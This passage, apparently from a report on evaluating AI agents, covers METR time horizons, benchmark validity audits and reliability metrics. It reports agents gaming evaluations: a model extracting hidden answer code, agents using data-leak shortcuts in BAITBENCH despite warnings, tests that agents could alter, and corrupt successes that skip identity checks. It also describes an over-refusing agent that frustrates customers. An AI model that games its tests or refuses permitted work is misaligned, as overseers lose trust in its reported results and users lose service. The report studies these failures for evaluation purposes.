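An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the exponent is about −0.30 and the predicted chance of success is about 43%. The curve is so flat that the model has a fair chance of success on tasks far beyond its horizon and often fails on tasks well within it.

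That 43% is an average over tasks. METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company therefore can't use the curve to estimate the model's chance of completing one particular two-hour job.

The curve also doesn't support claims about very high reliability. Extending the fit for Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, far shorter than most of the tasks used to fit the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, explaining that the estimate would need many more short tasks and would be very sensitive to broken ones.

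The choice of tasks also affects the estimated time horizon. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and those of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR corrected a statistical error in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizon for Opus 4.5 in the October data file as about 4.9 hours (294 minutes). These changes are small compared with the confidence interval, but someone comparing tables from different months could mistake them for progress or decline.

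### Where the task suite runs out

The suite needs tasks that the agent fails in order to locate its horizon. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Only five tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR therefore labels estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimate of 12 hours. Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

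GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, added another problem. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

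| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The five longest tasks have only 30 runs in total, so reclassifying a few runs can shift the top of the curve substantially.

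Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it suits a buyer who wants the work done as instructed. It may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

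### The November update and the dispute over realism

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer METR publication, appeared on November 20. Press accounts describe a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one work week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and lack confidence intervals. They also come from different tasks than the June estimates, so the increase from 11.3 hours to a week doesn't measure progress between the two models.

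The update also included tasks that tested judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

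These results support the common objection that the time horizon is measured only on tasks a computer can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the software tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Few of the tasks penalise mistakes or require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and none involves other agents. METR acknowledges the lack of realism and has found that agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

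*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, makes a related criticism by comparing forecasts based on the METR trend with OpenAI's figures for its own research work. It concludes that the length of internal task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Both trends can be correct, because automatically checked tasks leave out much of what makes research slow. The disagreement is mostly about extrapolation. A rising time horizon is good evidence that agents are getting better at long, well-specified software tasks, but applying it to a job with unclear goals requires separate evidence.

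### Choosing a testbed

The choice of benchmark should start from the decision that the result will inform. An airline that wants to know whether its agent can handle refunds needs a testbed with customers, a booking database and written rules, so τ-bench fits much better than OSWorld or a time horizon for software work. The airline should also decide how much supervision the agent will have. A success rate of 80% might save staff time if they approve every refund, but it would mean a mistake in one refund out of five if nobody checks the agent's work.

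A small pilot can then show whether the tasks are too easy or too hard to compare agents. If the current agent already completes 98 of 100 tasks, a better agent can complete at most two more. If every agent scores near zero, the testbed can't rank them either. One solution is to add harder tasks, and another is to use a score without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes such a measure, the expenditure horizon. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and METR estimated the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The estimates ran from $0 to $3,300. They are rough because the human cost, about $2,500 per 1% improvement, is based partly on interviews with two contributors.

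A model may have seen public tasks and their solutions in pretraining, which is called contamination. SWE-bench is at risk because its issues come from public projects. The airline could avoid contamination by writing its own tasks from recent requests, with the customers' details removed. It must also keep these tasks private during testing. METR, for instance, runs its private tasks on open models only through providers that don't retain the data.

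To check the grader, someone should read a sample of runs that it passed and a sample that it failed. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 10% of true successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. An agent with a true success rate $p$ then gets an expected score of

$$0.90\,p + 0.05\,(1-p).$$

A true rate of 60% appears as 56%, and 80% appears as 73%. The grader understates both agents' rates and shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 17. If its errors depend on the agent, for instance because a model judge scores a certain writing style higher, they can reverse the ranking.

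The airline also needs a human baseline to interpret the score, because the best achievable success rate is unknown. The comparison is fair only if staff have the same information and tools as the agent and are scored by the same grader. Timing the staff would let the airline estimate how much labour the agent could save.

### Cost and the number of runs

In June 2026, one pass over SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 with three leading models, according to public leaderboard figures cited in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The cost depends heavily on the combination of model and benchmark. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools, one pass cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5. Testing 30 versions of an agent at $760 per pass costs almost $23,000.

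Running fewer tasks is the usual way to save money on evaluation. EarlyEval instead stops individual runs once their outcome seems clear. Shi and colleagues trained one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, using other agents' runs on the same benchmark. After every step, the classifiers make predictions from signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. If either prediction has high enough confidence, EarlyEval ends the run and records that prediction as the result.

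At the recommended settings, this saved 13 to 26% of steps on three benchmarks, and 89 to 97% of the predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average and their ranking hardly changed. A looser setting saved 63% of steps on SWE-bench Verified but changed scores by 4.1 points.

The savings suit routine development better than a final measurement. Predictions of success were unreliable on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, so Shi and colleagues used only predictions of failure to rank agents there. That can only lower scores, and the best agents tended to lose the most, perhaps because they may recover from situations in which most others fail. OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points in one test, compared with an average of 2.0. EarlyEval also needs past runs, which a new private benchmark doesn't have, and it misses any rule the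 agent would have broken after the stopping point.

How to spend the remaining budget depends on the question. With $N$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the standard error of a success rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{Nk}},$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks and $V_{\text{runs}}$ how much results vary when the agent repeats a task. Take 90 tasks, of which the agent always solves 30, never solves 30 and solves the other 30 half the time. The variances are then 0.167 and 0.083. One run per task gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, and six runs reduce it only to 4.5. Spending the same money on single runs of 540 different tasks would reduce it to 2.2.

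The airline should therefore prefer more tasks over repeated runs if it wants to predict its agent's success with future customers. Repeated runs are more useful when it compares two similar versions of the agent on the same 90 tasks, because differences between tasks largely cancel out. Running each task six times instead of once then cuts the standard error of the difference from about 4.3 points to 1.8. Repeated runs are also necessary for estimating pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at one task.

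## Audits that check whether a benchmark score means what it claims

An airline can safely conclude from a 60% score on a customer-service benchmark that an agent can handle about six in ten requests, but only if the benchmark meets two conditions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls them task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the testers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

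The airline tasks in τ-bench show a failure of task validity. Some simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. But an agent that sends an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without using the airline's rules. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%.

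SWE-bench has a failure of outcome validity. One task is to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python plotting library, handle missing values in either of its two inputs. The unit test covers only the case where both inputs have missing values in the same rows. One agent's fix handled that case but raised an error when only one input had a missing value, and the grader still recorded a success.

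The two conditions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Zhu and colleagues introduce the idle agent as a failure of task validity, but in their detailed assessment τ-bench passes every task-validity check and loses points under outcome validity. Both classifications make sense, depending on how the task is defined. The task is too easy if the agent only has to leave the booking alone, but if the agent has to recognise that the rules forbid the change and tell the customer so, the grader doesn't check whether it did.

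### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such flaws before anyone relied on the scores. They began with 78 benchmarks that eight large AI companies had used to present new models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards, and narrowed these to 17 that test agents. They based the checklist on known faults in these benchmarks, good practice from software testing and their own experience. It has ten items on task validity, such as keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and 13 on reporting. The items on outcome validity depend on the kind of grader.

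Of the ten open-source benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. Only MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, came with measures of statistical significance. Only GAIA's developers had reported the score of a trivial agent, which is the simplest way to discover a problem like the one in τ-bench.

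Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how much some of the flaws matter:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counts as success on impossible requests | An idle agent passes 38% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The grader looks for page elements that websites have since changed | 13 of 46 tasks broken; score 28 points too low |
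| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Share of correct programs 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can alter the tests that grade them | 100% possible with no job done |

These effects aren't comparable. The KernelBench figures show real inflation, because they come from programs that an existing AI system wrote. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what a deliberately useless or dishonest agent could score, not that any agent on a leaderboard scored that way. An agent that looks up the ticket and then refuses passes legitimately.

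In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks in the affected subset are broken (28%), so an agent's score on that subset drops by 28 points only if it would otherwise have completed all 13. Those tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark's 369, so they can lower an agent's overall score by at most 3.5 points. Unlike most of the other flaws, this one makes agents look worse than they are, so audits that search only for undeserved passes would miss it.

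When an agent can earn points by refusing every request, the overall score can hide large differences between agents. Suppose a benchmark has 38 impossible requests and 62 possible ones. One agent refuses 36 of the impossible requests and completes 14 of the possible ones, perhaps because it refuses nearly everything. Another refuses only 10 of the impossible requests and completes 40 of the possible ones. Both score 50%, but the first would frustrate most customers and the second would often break the rules. Reporting a separate score for each group of requests would show the difference.

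### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

Few people write extra tests for hundreds of software projects by hand, so *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write them. The model read each issue and the project's code, found where tests would be useful and added them, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. The researchers then ran every new test on two versions of the program, one with the human developers' fix and one with an agent's fix that had passed the original tests. If the versions behaved differently, two researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

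The researchers found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same source. Agents had submitted 584 passing fixes for those 26 Verified tasks, and 92 of those fixes were wrong. The program that reads the test logs also often misread them, for instance when a test's name and result were on separate lines. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrong fixes in Verified, nearly as many as the new tests did.

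After both corrections, 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 40.9% of those on the Lite leaderboard changed rank. An appendix to the checklist paper swaps the two percentages, although its main text gives 24% for Verified. The incorrect figure of 41% for Verified has since appeared in other work. The checklist paper does not independently confirm these results, because it shares two authors with the paper that reported them.

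The problem looks larger when measured by changes in rank than by changes in score. Zhu and colleagues put the overestimate of agents' performance at about 2% on each set, but leaderboard entries are often so close that one or two points can reorder them. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, the agents in first and second place became tied for first. Their original order gives a buyer no reason to prefer one over the other, but the flaw matters little to a buyer comparing an agent at 60% with one at 30%.

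Yu and colleagues tested only fixes that had already passed, so their method could not find correct fixes that the original tests had rejected. OpenAI had tried to remove that kind of error in 2024 by having 93 professional developers screen the tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues still found weak tests in the screened set, so human review doesn't guarantee a sound grader.

### How experiments detect reward hacking

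The flaws above become more serious when agents look for them. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It can change a conclusion completely. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

Researchers have three main ways to detect cheating by agents. They can set tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so that every pass is evidence of cheating. They can compare a score that the agent sees with a hidden score on fresh data or tests. Or they can plant a shortcut in a task that can also be solved honestly, and count how often agents take it. The first method gives the clearest evidence, but an agent that cheats when nothing else works might not cheat when it has an honest option.

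Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, combine an optional shortcut with a hidden score. Their agents get a table of data and have to write a program that predicts a target value. In one of the three tasks, each row belongs to an entity $e$, such as a customer, and the target is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is a row's list of 50 features, and $\beta$ holds the weights that a model can legitimately learn. The offset $b_e$ is specific to each entity and unrelated to its features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can improve its public score by looking up each entity's past outcomes. This doesn't help on the hidden test set, which contains only new entities. Another task puts near-copies of training rows in the public test set. In the last task, the labels are random, with two equally likely values, so no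 method can score above 50% on average without cheating.

Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of these tasks, and two language models judged whether the final program depended on a shortcut. On average, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, but Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%. Agents took the shortcut most often in the task with repeated entities (82.5%) and least often in the one with random labels (16.3%).

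It is debatable whether all of this counts as "hacking". In half of the runs, the instructions asked only for the best public score. Using a customer's past behaviour to predict their future behaviour is ordinary statistics, and the agents had no way to know that the hidden test would contain only new customers. The other half of the runs give stronger evidence of hacking, because the prompt explicitly warned against overlapping entities, duplicates and other leaks. With this warning, the rate of shortcuts fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly.

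Another language model then read the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found signs of awareness in at least 88% of these runs, such as the agent naming the shortcut or questioning the method. Ignorance of the problem therefore doesn't explain most cases.

The hidden scores are consistent with the judges' verdicts. In the two tasks with numerical targets, the typical prediction error grew by 1.005 on the hidden test for runs judged to be hacking and by 0.012 for the rest. However, the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this agreement is weaker evidence than if they had judged independently. A more independent check would have judges read only the programs, then compare their verdicts with the hidden scores.

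### Shortcuts in existing benchmarks

Tests with planted shortcuts show what agents do when a shortcut is available, but not how often agents find shortcuts in the benchmarks that companies already use. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only when they had evidence that the benchmark had exposed a shortcut, that the agent had used it and that the grader had given credit for the result. For example, an agent that opens a hidden answer file and then ignores it hasn't distorted its score.

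They measure the distortion as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.9 with the shortcut and 0.3 once the testers remove it, $G$ is 0.6.

Shao and colleagues found evidence that shortcuts existed and were used in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another benchmark, AutoLab. Where a comparison was possible, $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These values cover only cases where the researchers had already found a shortcut, so they don't represent the average inflation across the 15 benchmarks. A language model made the initial judgments, although the researchers checked its citations against the logs.

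In one of their cases, an AutoLab task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any input in order. The agent submitted a published design known to be optimal and received full marks. Whether that score is misleading depends on the ability it is taken to measure. The agent broke no rule, and its answer would suit an engineer who needed a sorting network, but the score isn't evidence that the agent can discover such designs itself.

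### Corrupt success

An airline agent that refunds the right customer without checking their identity reaches the right end state but violates the procedure. Researchers call this corrupt success. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported by benchmarks were corrupt. At those rates, an agent with a reported success rate of 80% would have completed between 18% and 58% of its tasks properly.

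The seriousness of a violation depends on which rule the agent broke. Skipping an identity check exposes customers to fraud, while forgetting to greet them may not matter. An airline should count violations of each rule separately before it decides whether a high rate of corrupt success disqualifies an agent.

Sediqin and colleagues propose four checks that a benchmark's users can apply to a score after the run. They rerun the grader on the saved output, trace whether the agent computed its answer or wrote it down without computing it, compare the agent's final claim with what happened, and repeat the task five times to see whether the result holds. They tested five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Of the 84 recorded passes, 19 cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes cleared all four, and unstable results were the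 main reason the others did not.

The result on Agents' Last Exam is better read as a measure of how few passes come with full supporting evidence than as proof that the other 65 passes were false. A pass also fails the first check if nobody can rerun its grader offline, which shows a lack of evidence rather than a fault in the agent's work. An agent that passes three times in five may have done honest work each time. The checks also overlap, because the test for false claims relies on the rerun of the grader.

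### Validity of the whole protocol

Much of the work on benchmark quality focuses on the tasks and the grader. Shao and colleagues argue that validity is a property of the entire protocol, meaning everything between giving an agent a task and reporting a score. They divide a protocol into four parts: the environment, the information the agent receives, the scoring rule, and the verification that the agent earned its score in the intended way. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent couldn't have succeeded without that ability.

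On this view, the same tasks and tests can be valid in one setup and invalid in another. Suppose two companies run the same coding benchmark, built from public software projects, but only one gives its agent web search. That agent may find the published fix for an issue, while the other has to write its own, so their scores measure different abilities. A more capable agent can also change what the score measures if it notices a shortcut that earlier agents missed. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend repeating an audit whenever the tasks, the agents, the scaffold or the evaluator change.

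τ-bench's protocol also includes simulated customers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) summarises a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared them with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates differed by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated results were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average calibration error of 20.3%, compared with 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English. Correcting the tasks or the database check would not fix these problems.

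### Multiplying the sources of error

If several parts of a protocol are imperfect, one would like to know how much their errors matter together. Caban proposes multiplying them. Let $V_1$ be the validity of the tasks, $V_2$ that of the simulated users and $V_3$ that of the judgment, each between 0 and 1. The validity of the whole is then supposed to satisfy

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

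In Caban's illustration, a benchmark loses 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the judging. The product is

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42,$$

so less than half remains, although each part looks tolerable by itself.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Each value can be read as the share of runs in which that part works properly. If all the errors fall on the same runs, 70% of runs are sound. If no run has more than one error, the error shares add up to 75% and only 25% of runs are sound. The product, 0.42, lies between these extremes, so it isn't an upper limit, despite the sign in the formula.

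In real benchmarks, errors in the different parts are likely to be dependent. An idle agent passes τ-bench's impossible tasks whatever the simulated customer writes, so a flaw in the simulation can't affect those results further. An ambiguous task may confuse both the simulated customer and the judge. Caban expects the product to be too optimistic when one company's models do all three jobs, because shared biases can make each part look better than it is. That is a real danger, but the mistake would then be in the three values themselves. If the values are right, errors that coincide leave more sound runs than the product predicts.

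Finding correct values is also difficult. Caban sets $V_1$ for SWE-bench at 0.59, based on a misattributed figure of 41% for the share of rankings that changed. The correct figure for Verified would give 0.76, but it still measures changed rankings rather than invalid tasks. Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 5.2% of the Verified tasks, which would give about 0.95. For τ-bench, Caban combines 0.62, from the idle agent's 38% pass rate on airline tasks, with 0.88, from simulation errors on retail tasks. The idle agent passes only 6% of the retail tasks, and using that figure raises the product of the two values from 0.55 to 0.83.

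Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a theorem, and gives no total for any real benchmark. The obstacle to calculating one is $V_3$, which he defines as agreement between raters. A grader that applies a fixed rule always agrees with itself, so its consistency is no evidence that its grades are correct. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France would accept "Paris is not the capital".

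Despite these objections, several modest flaws can still add up to a serious one. But a single number for total validity would look far more precise than the evidence allows. It would also hide the direction of each error, and an airline needs to know whether its benchmark makes agents look too good or too bad. A more direct method is to have experts check a random sample of complete runs, each from the task to the score. The share of wrong results then includes all the errors, in whatever combination they occur.

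### What a repair changes

Most of the flaws these audits find can be repaired, and a repaired benchmark can still be informative. Zhu and colleagues showed this with CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, which some of them had helped to build. For one type of attack, the grader counted a sign that an agent had tried it as a success, which inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Agents could also trigger a success signal without going through the target website, and closing this shortcut lowered success rates by a further 10%. The repaired benchmark's estimate of what the agents can do is more useful for assessing the danger.

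Repairing SWE-bench had a smaller effect. About three quarters of the entries on the Verified leaderboard kept their rank after Yu and colleagues corrected the tests and the log parser. The original scores were therefore good enough to compare agents roughly, but not to rank agents with similar scores.

Fixing a benchmark can also remove a useful test. Deleting the impossible requests from τ-bench would be the easiest way to stop an agent that does nothing from passing, but the benchmark would then no longer test whether agents refuse when they should. A better fix would keep those requests and require the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal. The grader would have to accept many wordings of that explanation, which might require a model judge, whose accuracy would also need checking.

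Scores from before and after a benchmark repair shouldn't be compared directly, since the same agent might score 60% before the repair and 45% after it. Benchmark developers can give each version its own name and rerun earlier agents on the new one. If they saved the agents' outputs, as the SWE-bench leaderboard's organisers did with many submitted fixes, they can often regrade those instead of paying for new runs. Regrading doesn't work when the repair changes the task or closes a shortcut that agents had used, because the saved outputs don't show what the agents would have done under the new conditions.

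## How reliable agents are under repeated and perturbed runs

Even a sound benchmark usually reports an average, which can be the same for very different agents. Suppose the airline's agent completes 80% of refund requests. It might complete the same 80 requests out of 100 every time, and then the airline can learn to send the other 20 to its staff. Or it might have an 80% chance of completing any request on each attempt, so nobody can predict which customers it will fail.

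Repeated runs tell these two agents apart. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^$k$ is the chance that all of them do. For the agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 is 0.9997 and pass^5 is 0.33. For the agent that always completes the same 80% of requests, both average 0.80. Pass@5 is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, as a programmer can with unit tests. Pass^5 is more useful to the airline, which can't issue five refunds and keep the best one.

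Another measure, outcome consistency, is $(2p-1)^2$ for a single task, where $p$ is the chance of success. It is 0.36 when $p$ is 80% and 0 when $p$ is 50%, the point at which results are hardest to predict. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose for agents. They studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four recurring concerns:

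| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resource use |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
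| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

To score outcome consistency on a whole benchmark, the researchers average $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the observed success rate on each task. With few runs per task, this score overstates consistency, because an agent can succeed or fail every time by luck. Over five runs, an agent with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.20 on average instead of 0, and one with a true success rate of 80% scores 0.49 instead of 0.36.

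The two metrics for actions compare every pair of runs. Suppose the airline agent looks up the booking and then checks the customer's identity in one run, reverses these steps in another, and finishes both runs with a refund and a message. The pair scores 1 for the mix of actions, which is identical, and 0.5 for their order, which differs in two of four positions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving these metrics out for creative work, where varied actions can be good.

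Each robustness metric is a ratio of success rates,

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under changed conditions}}{\text{normal success rate}},\, 1\right).$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when customers word their requests differently scores 0.90.

For safety, let $S_{\text{comp}}$ be the share of tasks without a rule violation, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ one minus the average severity of the violations that occur. The safety score is

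$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint because it depends on rare events, which an average would hide. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose almost nothing in a combined score.

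The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks or a minor violation (0.25) in 4% of tasks. An airline should look directly at the counts of severe violations.

### What the repeated runs found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on the 165 questions of GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding another 24 with known errors.

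Each agent ran every task five times. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The researchers also changed data formats, such as dates and field names, and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, even for the latest models. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

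Rewording the task hurt performance more than tool faults did. Most models scored close to 1 on tool faults and format changes, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely, especially on GAIA. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can end up running an entirely different web search, whereas τ-bench allows only a few sensible sequences of tool calls.

The mildness of the test may explain much of the result for tool faults. In the published pseudocode, the code that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. In a run with ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of encountering a fault.

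The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which makes random sampling a less likely explanation for the low consistency. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely, and this can change the rest of the run. Agents in use often run at higher temperatures, so they may be even less consistent.

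But this setting complicates the comparison over time. Reasoning models don't let users choose the temperature, so the researchers kept the default settings for them. Five of the six reasoning models date from 2025 or 2026, so some of the newest models may have sampled more randomly than the older ones. This would hide part of any progress in consistency.

The evidence also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and other scaffolds could produce different results. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points. GPT-4o judged the safety of each run and may have made errors. It found fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common kind.

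### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that a developer can find and fix, while the other fails on a different set each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this problem would disappear for an agent that never fails, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could correctly report full confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from that point, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents master the old ones.

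The consistency formula shows how large such differences can be. If the average success rate over all tasks is $\bar p$, outcome consistency can't fall below $(2\bar p-1)^2$, which is its value when every task has the same chance of success. At 60% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but it is at least 0.81 at 95% and at least 0.96 at 99%. The objection therefore gets stronger as agents improve. Even at 99%, though, an airline with 100,000 requests would have 1,000 failures and would still want to know which requests were likely to fail.

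### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, it completes 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5.

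The table shows three invented agents that each complete 70 of 100 refund requests:

| Agent | Stated confidence and results | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 requests (70 succeed) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| B | 90% on 60 requests (54 succeed), 40% on the other 40 (16 succeed) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| C | 99% on 60 requests (54 succeed), 90% on the other 40 (16 succeed) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

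The calibration score is one minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. The Brier score combines both qualities. With confidence $c_i$ and result $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), it is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the airline decide which requests to pass to staff. With agent B, the airline can automate the 60 confident cases and expect 54 to succeed. Agent C is badly overconfident, but it ranks cases as well as B does, so the airline could do the same with C once it knew not to trust a confidence of 90%.

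Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after each task. Calibration had clearly improved in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, the improvement made little practical difference. For most models, the most confident answers were no more accurate than a random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

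The overall reliability score measures predictability with the Brier score, which rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports its true success rate scores 0.79 if that rate is 70% and 0.95 if it is 95%. So part of the small gain in overall reliability may simply reflect higher accuracy.

### Estimating uncertainty before the agent acts

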